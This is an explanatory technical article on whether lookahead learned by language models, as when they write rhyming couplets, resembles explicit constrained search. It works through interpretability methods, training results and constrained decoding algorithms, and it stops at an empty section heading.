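# Whether learned lookahead in language models resembles explicit constrained search

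## Background: writing left to right under a constraint that comes later

A rhyming couplet is a pair of lines that end on the same sound. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, for a couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models are neural networks that write text from left to right, one short piece at a time, and in ordinary use they don't revise a piece once they have written it. The second line has to make sense after the first and rhyme with "grab it", but the rhyme comes only at the last word, after the model has already written the other six.

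A requirement on the finished text, such as this rhyme, is a constraint. To meet such constraints, programmers have built explicit search procedures that generate candidates, score them and keep the best. Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes even though nobody programmed such a procedure into it. It may use some form of lookahead, which means using information about possible later steps to choose the present one. Lookahead need not involve a search, and how closely learned lookahead resembles explicit search is an open research question. The answer also matters to the debate about mesa-optimization, the possibility that training produces a model that itself searches for options scoring high on an objective represented inside it.

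### Tokens, probabilities and the forward pass

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given the text so far, the network runs once through all its layers (a forward pass) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has about 100,000 entries. A sampling procedure outside the network picks one token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. The procedure can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, as Lindsey and colleagues did to get the rabbit line.

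The probability of a whole line follows by multiplication. For a line of n tokens after some prompt,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Choosing the most probable token at every step does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. The first text has probability 0.18 and the second has 0.36, but a procedure that always takes the most probable token produces the first.

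Early choices matter even more when the text must meet a constraint later. A second line that begins "He washed it under water from the" reads well after a first line about a carrot that ends in "grab it". But the words that could sensibly come next (tap, well, pump) do not rhyme with "grab it", even though no single word in the line was a mistake. Lines are easily long enough for this to happen. In the couplets that Ma and Rui collected from open models for *Where's the Plan?* (2026), the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break.

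Most current language models are transformers, and only a little of their construction matters here. At each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, its running internal state, which starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer adds two updates to that state. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, simplified slightly,

state after the layer = state before it + attention update + MLP update.

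The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update works on each position separately. Information moves between positions through attention, which gives each position a set of weights over itself and the positions before it, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from them. After the last layer, the network multiplies the state h at the final position by a matrix W and rescales the result into probabilities. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) writes this as Softmax(Wh).

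Information therefore moves only forward through the text, and the model can produce the rhyme in two ways. When it predicts the last word, it can use attention to retrieve the sound of "grab it" from earlier in the text. Or its layers can compute something about the ending much earlier, at the line break, and store it in the state there, where every later position can access it.

### The parts of a search

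A small maze can show what a search consists of. A walker turns left (L) or right (R) three times and ends in one of eight rooms. The rooms hold different numbers of coins. Before setting off, the walker can study a floor plan with the coins marked on it.

| Route | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

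The eight routes are the set of options. A generator produces candidates from that set, here in alphabetical order. The order hardly matters with eight routes, but a line of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁴⁰ possible versions, so the result depends almost entirely on which few the generator produces. A route's score is the number of coins at its end.

The scores are at the ends of the routes, but the walker has to choose a first turn, so the search has to pass the scores back to the start. Each junction gets the higher of the two values beyond it. The best score past LL is 2 and the best past LR is 1, so turning left at the start is worth 2. The best score past RL is 9 and the best past RR is 3, so turning right is worth 9, and the walker should turn right.

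The remaining two parts are a stopping rule and revision. A stopping rule determines when the search ends. If the rule is to stop at the first route worth at least five coins, the walker stops at RLR, the sixth route, and never checks the other two. Revision means replacing a provisional choice when a better one turns up. After two routes, the walker's plan was LLR, worth two coins, but the walker later replaced it with RLR.

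Real programs often have some of these parts and lack others. Revision is the difficult one in text generation. The walker revises a plan on paper before taking a step, but a language model under ordinary sampling outputs a token with every pass. It has to revise in its internal states before it outputs the token, or by writing a new draft.

### Three ways to arrive at the same line

An onlooker at the first junction sees only that the walker turns right. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) uses a similar junction to make the point that quite different processes can end in the same action. The walker may have compared the paths. The turn may instead be a cached response, if the walker has been through this maze fifty times and no longer consults the plan. Or the walker may follow a local rule, such as always taking the wider corridor, which here is the one on the right.

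In poetry, the counterpart of the local rule is improvisation, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) defines as choosing the rhyme word only when the model must emit it. This can work. After "His hunger was like a starving", a hungry animal fits the sense and a word that sounds like "grab it" fits the rhyme, so "rabbit" fits both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected to find this, with two parallel paths meeting at the last word, but their experiments pointed to a rhyme word already present at the line break. Improvisation fails on lines like the one about washing the carrot, where no available word satisfies both sense and rhyme.

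A learned shortcut corresponds to the cached response. Training text contains many rhymes, and a network could learn to go straight from "carrot" and "grab it" to "rabbit", and from there to openings that suit that word. Researchers call this amortization, which means training a network to directly give an answer that would otherwise need a search each time. The shortcut is real lookahead, because the later word influences the earlier ones, but the network never compares candidate endings.

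If the network searched internally, it would represent several possible endings, such as "rabbit" and "habit", score each by how well a sensible line could lead up to it, and use the scores to choose how the line begins.

The finished line may look the same in all three cases, but a large sample of lines narrows the possibilities a little. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) takes second lines that a model wrote, removes the first line and the final word, and has the model supply a new final word. If the new word still belongs to the old rhyme family more often than chance allows, even with no first line to rhyme with, then the middle of the line already favoured that rhyme, which pure improvisation would not explain. The test cannot distinguish a shortcut from a search, since either would produce this result.

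A further test for the walker is to move the nine coins to room LLL. Someone who studies the plan will now turn left, while someone acting from habit will still turn right. Even this test is less clean for networks. A network trained on thousands of different floor plans may have learned to map a plan directly to a first turn. It would then handle the moved coins without comparing routes, at least if the new plan resembles those it trained on. Sion mentions another intermediate case from reinforcement learning, the successor representation, which stores predictions of where the agent will end up, so the agent can choose flexibly without simulating every path when it decides.

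### Probes, steering and activation patching

To get further, researchers have to look at the internal states, and most of the evidence on lookahead comes from three methods.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal state. They label states from many inputs with that information, then test how well the probe predicts the labels on new inputs. English articles are a useful case because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has yet to write. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), a probe read the late-layer state at the point where the model picks the article, and its top five predictions included the token after the article about 90% of the time.

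The probe result alone does not show that the model plans the noun and fits the article to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far in advance, even though the task requires no planning. Barez and colleagues also note that internal states contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Probes in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) recovered a property well above chance even when it was scattered through synthetic data as random noise and so could not help with the task.

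Ma and Rui point out a version of this problem in couplets. If the model attends strongly from the line break to the last word of the first line, the state at the line break will contain that word's sound, and a probe will find it there whether or not anything downstream uses it. A common precaution is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its score. This guards against a probe so flexible that it can learn anything, but it doesn't test whether the network uses the information.

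Steering tests whether a model uses the information in its state by changing that state. Researchers add a direction to the state during a forward pass and observe how the output changes. The direction is often the average state on one kind of input minus the average on another. Maar and colleagues, for example, take first lines that rhyme with "pain" and first lines that rhyme with "sick" and compute the difference between the average states at the end of the line. They then add 1.5 times that difference at a single token and count how often the next line ends with the new rhyme.

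Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the same part from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three forward passes. The first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and stores the internal states. The second runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one layer and position with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the swapped state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

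Both methods give causal evidence, but both are easy to over-interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction can work through pathways the network does not normally use, and may fail on other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two kinds of patching. Putting a state from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while putting a corrupted state into a normal run tests whether the original was necessary. The results can differ. If either of two components can do a job alone, corrupting only one changes nothing, and a researcher who ran only the second test on each would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A positive result also concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If they differ only in the landmark they name, patching can locate the components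 that handle the landmark, but not those that recognise that the sentence asks for a place.

If patching the state at the line break changes the rhyme of the second line, then something at the line break controls the ending. It could be the word "rabbit", or it could be only the sound of "grab it", which the model stores and uses to choose a rhyming word when it reaches the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require two separate effects before they call it planning. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write the words that make the later one fit. Their counterexample is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as early as "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but it would have written "is"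 anyway.

A model that passes both tests has not improvised, but it may have used a shortcut instead of a search. Patching shows that a state affects what comes after it, but reveals little about how the lower layers produced that state. To show that the model searches, researchers would need to find that it represents several endings together, that something works as a score for each, and that changing one of the scores changes which ending the model chooses.

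## How next-token probabilities can contain the future without a search

When a model starts its second line with words that can still lead to "rabbit", it has given those words a higher probability than the meaning of the first line alone would justify. Probability theory determines exactly how much higher that probability should be.

### The rule for writing under a constraint

Let s be the text so far, x a candidate for the next token, and C the event that the finished text meets the constraint. P stands for the model's ordinary probabilities. By the definition of conditional probability,

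P(x | s, C) = P(x | s) × P(C | s, x) / P(C | s).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(x | s, C) ∝ P(x | s) × P(C | s, x).

The last factor is the success probability, the chance that a text beginning with s and x will meet the constraint if the model generates the rest as usual. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can come next.

| Token | Ordinary probability | Success probability | Product | Probability under the constraint |
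| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives the last column. A is the more natural word, but it usually leads to text that breaks the constraint, so a writer who has to meet it should choose B nearly three times out of four.

The multiplication is trivial, but the success probability is not. Written out, it is a sum over every possible continuation y that meets the constraint:

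P(C | s, x) = Σ P(y | s, x), over all y for which the text s, x, y meets C.

For an eight-token line, that again means checking 10⁴⁰ possibilities. The sum can also go one token at a time, since the success probability of a prefix is the average over its possible next tokens, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(C | s) = Σₓ P(x | s) × P(C | s, x).

In the maze, each junction got the higher of the two values beyond it because the walker would choose well at later turns. A prefix gets an average instead, because the formula assumes that the model makes its later choices without regard to the constraint. If a walker needs five coins and turns at random after the first junction, the probability of success is 0 on the left and 1/4 on the right. Some decoding algorithms explicitly estimate the probability of success at every token.

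### Why a perfect predictor needs no lookahead procedure

Of 1,000 texts that begin with s and are sampled with the ordinary probabilities, about 700 continue with A and 300 with B. Discarding every text that breaks the constraint leaves 70 of the 700 and 180 of the 300. Among these 250 texts, A follows s in 28% and B in 72%.

A model that learned to predict this filtered collection perfectly would therefore give A and B exactly the probabilities that the rule demands, and it would only have to match frequencies to do so. The counts don't show that B is common because it leads to a rhyme. A lookup table of prefixes and counts would give the same probabilities, correctly accounting for later rhymes at every step without any procedure for looking ahead. So when a model's probabilities favour openings that can still rhyme, the success probabilities have got into the model somehow, but we can't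 tell how from its output alone.

No real model can be such a table, because most long prefixes never occur twice. A network has to produce adjusted probabilities for lines it has never seen. It could work through candidate endings each time, or it could rely on amortization, which here means learning from the results of searches already done. Poets search for rhymes by trying words and crossing them out, and a network trained on their published couplets is trained only on the results. After training, it uses one forward pass per token whether the rhyme is hard or easy. But amortization may fail on cases unlike those in training, where a fresh search would still check whether an ending fits.

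Programmers sometimes amortize on purpose. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) mentions the option of training a next-token model to imitate one that scores whole texts. It calls this "compiling system 2 into system 1", using psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (system 2) and fast, automatic thinking (system 1).

### The equivalence with models that score whole texts

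An energy-based model gives each complete text y a score R(y) and makes the text's probability proportional to exp(R(y)). Because the score is computed from the whole text, it can depend directly on whether a line rhymes. But turning scores into probabilities requires summing exp(R(y)) over all possible texts, and there are far too many to compute that sum.

It might seem that only this kind of model can take the ending into account. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two kinds can express exactly the same distributions, and they gave the formula for translating one into the other. Split the score of a text into contributions r(s, x), one for each token x added to a prefix s. Let q(s, x) be the number that a next-token model assigns to x before rescaling its outputs into probabilities. The two models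 agree if

q(s, x) = r(s, x) + V(s, x), where V(s) = log Σₓ exp q(s, x).

V(s, x) is the value of the prefix after x is added, and it is zero once the text has ended. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) call this equation the soft Bellman equation. It passes scores back from the ends of the texts, as in the maze, but uses a soft maximum, which also gives some credit to lower-scoring options. With coins as scores, the left turn in the maze has a soft value of 2.49 and the right turn 9.00, compared with 2 and 9 under the ordinary maximum.

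The rule above for constrained writing is a special case of the soft Bellman equation. Let r(s, x) be log P(x | s), and subtract a penalty for every finished text that breaks the constraint. As the penalty grows without limit, V(s) approaches log P(C | s), and the soft Bellman equation becomes the logarithm of the rule.

Converting a whole-text model into a next-token model with this formula takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Training avoids this calculation. Blondel and colleagues show that the distribution with the lowest possible next-token loss is the same one the best energy-based model would reach. They checked this on tiny synthetic languages, where they could compute the full sum, and the two kinds of model converged to the same loss.

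Blondel and colleagues conclude that a next-token model "inherently has the ability to look ahead", provided that it learns q properly. This is a strong condition, since the theorem assumes a model that can represent any function and a training process that finds the best one. A real network receives only the text so far, yet its output must include a value that sums over all possible futures. They acknowledge this difficulty and leave open how much harder the task is than scoring a finished text. The equivalence also holds for the lookup table, and even for a crude model that predicts each word from the previous one, so it gives no evidence that a particular network runs anything like the backward pass in the equation.

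### Computing ahead for later tokens

At each position, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. In the example, a model that ignored the constraint and kept the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3 would have an average loss 0.37 nats (the usual unit of loss) higher than one that gave 0.28 and 0.72. Next-token training therefore directly rewards lookahead wherever the ending affects the next word. Most lines of verse probably have only a few such positions, and the reward at each is likely to be smaller than in this example.

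Because later positions can use attention to read the state at the line break, training also adjusts the computation there to reduce errors at the rhyme word, even if that doesn't help predict the word right after the break. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching. Under their rival explanation, breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information turns out to be useful later.

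To separate the two, they trained models "myopically", blocking the training signal from the loss at later positions to the computation at earlier ones. A myopic model can still attend to its earlier states, but training doesn't shape those states for later use.

They first built a task that requires pre-caching. The input is a series of random numbers. With probability p, the target at a position is the sum of a sine function applied to each of the ten preceding numbers; otherwise it is the current number. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if each position computes its own sine in the first layer and stores it for later positions to use. With p at only 0.01, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.096, while the myopic model reached 1.10, barely better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Training can therefore produce computation that is useful only at later positions, even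 when those positions rarely need it.

Ordinary and myopic training gave similar results on natural language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis in small models. The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although for that experiment they started from existing models rather than training from scratch.

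Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. The two results are hard to compare because the data and models differ, and because Rofin and colleagues also cut the signal from later positions to the weights that prepare a position's information for attention. Their myopic models still learned simple syntax about as well as ordinary ones.

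Rofin and colleagues also point to a source of apparent foresight that neither hypothesis covers. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at one position will also appear at others, where it may serve no purpose. This is another reason to be cautious when a probe finds a future word early.

They then looked in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for features that affect later predictions more than the immediate one. If pre-caching explained the model's lookahead, these features should best predict tokens further ahead. The correlation was negative, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But their test used general text and tokens a few steps away, and a rhyme constrains a later word much more than most text does.

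Models could still plan backward even if breadcrumbs explain most lookahead. A representation of "rabbit" that shapes the words before it is useful for both the next token and the later rhyme, so it fits the definition of a breadcrumb, and a myopic model could in principle learn it.

### Teacher forcing and the path-star task

Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something different. When training reaches the rhyme word in the carrot couplet, the model has already been given "His hunger was like a starving". Whoever wrote the line planned it to reach the rhyme, so the model can predict the last word without planning ahead.

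Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task in which this help prevents learning altogether. A path-star graph has a central node with several arms, each a chain of nodes. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the central node and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice. One way to make it is to follow every arm outwards and see which one reaches the goal. The other is to start at the goal and trace its arm back to the centre, which is much easier because each node has only one predecessor.

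With teacher forcing, however, the model can predict every node after the first without knowing the goal. It finds the connection that starts from the node it has just been given and copies the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following his coach's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only predicting the first node can still train it to trace an arm. That training signal is weak because the prediction is right only if every step of the trace is right, so partly learning to trace doesn't improve it.

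Transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, both fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the correct arm only about as often as chance, 1/d for d arms. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the cheat. Models that learned to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, did far better, so this kind of model could learn the method.

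Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing happens with stories, where a model might learn to write a resolution that fits the backstory without learning to plan the backstory. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best solution to next-token training does include lookahead, so the problem must be that training fails to reach it. The two positions partly agree, because Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a next-token model can represent any distribution, and their objection concerns what training finds in practice.

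Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the broader lesson. He made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training by hiding or randomly replacing some of the earlier answer tokens. Listing each arm's connections in order, though still mixed with those of other arms, also helped. He argues that models fail because the task offers no easier version to practise on, and that the cheat alone would not prevent learning. Hiding two nodes helps, in his view, because it forces the model to learn a short trace before a long one. Training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and he used at most five arms.

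Lookahead may be easier to learn from ordinary text than from path-star graphs. Ordinary text contains a range of lookahead problems, from choosing "an" before "accountant" to setting up a rhyme a line ahead, and partial success on any of them lowers the loss.

### Predicting several tokens at once

If seeing the correct earlier tokens makes planning unnecessary, one remedy is to train the model to predict later tokens before it sees the earlier ones. In multi-token prediction, the model has several outputs at each position, one for the next token, one for the token after that, and so on. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models this way and then had them generate answers using only the next-token output. On path-star graphs with two arms, training models to predict one extra token at each position raised accuracy from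 50% to 100%.

They also tried branching trees that require a choice at every step, which makes the Clever Hans cheat useless. Ordinary training now made progress, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. On a logic task where the model must assign true or false to variables so that a formula holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

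Huang and colleagues proved that a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest star graph learns to attend to the goal in its first layer and find the node that leads there in its second. The extra output gives the first layer its own training signal, which ordinary training mixes with the second layer's. They saw the same attention pattern in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs. The network plans backwards from the goal, and this works well, but it has learned to go directly to the arm that leads to the goal without comparing the arms.

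Multi-token training may help less outside such puzzles. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed internal states into short codes and measured how much information the codes for a prompt shared with the codes for later parts of the output. How far ahead this shared information reached depended mainly on the task. Multi-token training reduced short-sightedness only modestly.

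### Reinforcement learning and the pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is demanding for a network to implement, so training may produce it only after simpler ways of lowering the loss run out. Teacher forcing further reduces the pressure to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" incurs a small loss, then receives the correct "an" and continues from there. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it has written itself. If it writes "a", it has to continue from "a", which may lower the reward for the whole text. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect such training to put more pressure on a model to plan.

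In the example with A and B, suppose a text earns a reward of 1 if it meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Texts that begin with A earn 0.1 on average, those that begin with B earn 0.6, and the overall average is 0.25. A standard update makes choices that did better than average more likely, so it moves probability from A to B. Training now adjusts the probability of an early token directly, based on how often the model's own texts meet the constraint after that token.

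Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Blondel and colleagues note that the ideal result is then an energy-based model, which multiplies each text's original probability by the exponential of its reward, and that training distils it into a next-token model. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a very weak penalty, the ideal result approaches the constrained distribution, which gives A a probability of 0.28 and B 0.72. This is another case of amortization, because the model tries out many texts during training and its weights retain what worked. A model could therefore have excellent lookahead after reinforcement learning without searching when it writes.

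The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis with path-finding experiments, reports that training on example solutions teaches models which items tend to occur together, and that reinforcement learning does better mainly because the model explores. This supports the prediction that reinforcement learning helps with planning tasks, but Hanna and Ameisen propose a different cause for the gain. The paper also found that basic policy-gradient training, which uses updates like the one above, makes a model's solutions less varied.

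*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) trained models on their own outputs by matching statistics of those outputs to statistics of reference texts, with no reward for correctness. The resulting models were as accurate as models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This fits the idea that training on a model's own outputs is what matters, although accuracy does not measure planning.

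Hanna and Ameisen found mixed results when they compared Qwen-3 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The untuned models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", so on-policy training can't be necessary for this simple kind of planning. The tuned models were much better at choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a number they had yet to write, which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to the large amount of mathematics in the instruction-tuning data. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same constrained writing task, one with teacher forcing and one on its own outputs. It would then change each copy's internal representation of the planned word and measure how early in the line the text is affected.

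## Algorithms that estimate the future while writing forwards

Beam search is the most common search procedure for text. At each step, the program extends every partial text it has kept with every possible next token, then keeps the k most probable results. With k = 1, this is the same as always taking the most probable next token. With k = 2, it would have found the text with probability 0.36 that the one-token rule missed in the earlier example.

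Beam search fails on a late constraint because it ranks candidates only by what is already written. Suppose that after the first line about the carrot, the model gives "He" a probability of 0.6 and "His" 0.2, and a beam of two keeps both. At the next step, "He washed" has probability 0.30, "He peeled" 0.24 and "His hunger" 0.10. The program drops "His hunger" five words before the rhyme it could have reached. When the program checks the endings, it can choose only from lines about washing and peeling. A wider beam delays the problem, but the number of possible prefixes grows 100,000-fold with each token.

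### Sorting partial texts by the words they contain

Grid beam search keeps a separate beam for each number of required tokens already in the text, so texts that contain a required word don't compete with texts that lack it. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, designed it mainly for machine translation, where a user may require a certain term. At every step, the search can extend a text with the model's own suggestions, start a required phrase, or continue a phrase it has started. The last two options add a required token and move the text up to the next beam. Only texts in the top beam, which contain all the required tokens, can count as finished.

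If the required word is "rabbit", grid beam search keeps two beams, one for texts that contain the word and one for texts that don't. At each step the program tries adding "rabbit" to every text that lacks it, so it tests the word at every position. "He washed rabbit" gets a very low probability, and a later placement will usually score higher. But the beam without "rabbit" is still an ordinary beam, so it drops "His hunger" at the second step as before, and the program then has to attach "rabbit" to a line about washing. Grid beam search therefore chooses a position for the required word without choosing earlier words that prepare for it.

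Placing required terms well already improves translations. Hokamp and Liu tested translations of software manuals with automatically collected terminology, scoring them by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. From English to Portuguese, the score was 15.4 without the terms, 18.3 with the terms inserted at random, 20.4 with the terms at the beginning, and 29.2 with the terms placed by grid beam search.

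When several words are required, the method compares texts that contain the same number of them, even if the words differ, and tends to keep the texts with the common ones. Papay and Klinger (2026) found in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* that this bias makes rare words come later in the text. In a task where Llama 3.1 8B had to use sets of related words, the correlation between a word's frequency and its position was −0.28. An older method avoids the bias by keeping a beam for every possible set of words already used, but five required words then need 32 beams instead of six.

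Their "fair" version subtracts an estimated penalty for the words still missing, based on how improbable each one is on average. With this change, the correlation shrank to −0.06 and the program found more probable texts. The estimate needs no extra runs of the model, but it ignores context, so "rabbit" gets the same penalty after "a starving" as after "water from the".

### NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding

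A\* is a classic algorithm for finding the shortest route. It adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance still to go, and always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) adapts this idea to text by estimating the future from the model's own continuations.

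The user writes the constraints as clauses joined by AND. Each clause lists options joined by OR, and an option can require a phrase or forbid one. For the carrot couplet, the constraint might be

(rabbit OR habit) AND (NOT carrot).

For each new token, the program then does the following.

1. It extends each text on the beam with possible next tokens.
2. It discards candidates that break a clause, for example by using a forbidden word.
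3. It lets the model continue each remaining candidate for a few tokens and computes a score.
4. It sorts the candidates into groups, to keep the beam varied, and takes high-scoring ones from each group.

The score has three parts:

score = log P(text so far) + λ₁ × (share of a required phrase already written) + λ₂ × log(best chance of a missing phrase in the lookahead).

The middle part rewards unfinished phrases, such as when a text ends in "apple" and so has half of "apple tree". For the last part, the program reads off how probable the missing phrase would be at each position in the continuation and takes the highest value. The user sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

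We work through the first step of the carrot line by hand. The probabilities are invented, each word counts as one token, and the line ends once a rhyme word appears. The lookahead always takes the most probable token, and λ₂ is 1. No required phrase is half-written, so the middle part is zero.

| Candidate | Probability | Lookahead | Best chance of "rabbit" or "habit" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
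| He | 0.6 | washed it under water from the tap | 0.001 | −0.51 − 6.91 = −7.42 |
| His | 0.2 | hunger was like a starving dog | 0.2 | −1.61 − 1.61 = −3.22 |

The program chooses "His", although "He" is three times as probable. The lookahead ended in "dog", but the program also checked "rabbit" at that position and found a probability of 0.2. With λ₂ = 1, the score is the logarithm of the product in the rule for constrained writing, except that the best chance on one continuation replaces the success probability. With λ₂ below about 0.2, the program would choose "He". After choosing "His", the program repeats the process for the second word.

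This greedy lookahead follows a single continuation. The beam version uses a small beam search to produce several continuations, the sampling version draws several at random, and a "soft" version feeds the model a weighted average of possible tokens at each step. Lu and colleagues found that the versions differed little in quality, and the greedy version was fastest.

The horizon, or number of tokens in the lookahead, mattered more. With a horizon of four, the lookahead after "His" in the example would stop at "hunger was like a", just before the place where "rabbit" becomes likely. In their tests, quality peaked at a horizon of five to seven tokens and then declined, probably because distant predictions are poor. The rhyme words in Ma and Rui's couplets came eight tokens after the line break on average, slightly beyond that range.

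Lu and colleagues compared the method with plain NeuroLogic, which uses the same clauses and pruning but no lookahead. The first number in each pair below is BLEU, and the second is the percentage of required items that appear in the text.

| Task | NeuroLogic | With greedy lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences from given concepts, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 26.7 / 97.7 | 28.2 / 97.8 |
| The same, GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 24.7 / 96.7 | 28.6 / 97.1 |
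| English–German translation with fixed terms | 26.5 / 95.1 | 26.7 / 95.8 |
| Descriptions of tables, 0.1% of the training data | 47.6 / 97.6 | 49.2 / 100.0 |
| Questions from keywords, no training data | 11.2 / 90.6 | 14.7 / 100.0 |

On the first task, grid beam search scored 18.4 and 97.4, so it included nearly as many of the concepts but in much worse sentences. For the words "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", it generated a sentence in which a dog "is run over by a ball", while NeuroLogic with lookahead generated one about a dog running with a ball in its mouth. Where plain NeuroLogic already included most of the required words, lookahead mainly improved the sentences.

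The algorithm lacks A\*'s guarantee, because a beam of fixed width can permanently discard the prefix of the best text. It also needs a list of acceptable words, so someone has to work out the rhymes before it starts.

Lookahead can also help with constraints on a running total. In *Adaptive and Personalized Exercise Generation for Online Language Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2023) wanted to generate practice sentences with a set total difficulty. Scoring only the words written so far pushed difficult words towards the start of the sentence, so they added the estimated difficulty of the next few words to the score.

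### Why forbidding illegal tokens distorts the text

Masking takes much less computation. It sets the probability of any token that would break the constraint to zero and rescales the rest. Many programs use it to make models write valid code or data. If a legal continuation always exists, every finished text obeys the constraint, but masking generates some texts too often and others too rarely.

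For example, a model might begin a text with token A with probability 0.7 or token B with probability 0.3, and the next token might determine whether the text is legal. The chance of a legal text is 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. Neither A nor B is itself illegal, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged. After A, masking removes next tokens that hold 90% of the probability and makes the rest ten times as probable. After B, it removes 40% of the probability and makes the rest 1.67 times as probable. Correct conditioning would instead multiply the probability of every legal text by 4, because the model's texts are legal a quarter of the time. With masking, 70% of the finished texts begin with A, when only 28% should.

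In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) prompted a model with "The Fed says" and forbade words of more than five letters. Under masking, the model wrote "infl" and "mortg", which were within the limit, but then could not finish "inflation" or "mortgage" without exceeding it.

Masking takes effect too late to help with constraints at the end of a text. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A masking program attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment about a suspect, while their method, Ctrl-G, produced a sentence about a man and a woman walking in the park. They point out that masking amounts to assigning a success probability of 1 to every token that could still satisfy the constraint and 0 to the rest.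 In a rhyming line, almost any word could still work until the last one, so masking gives no guidance until that word.

### Training a classifier to predict success

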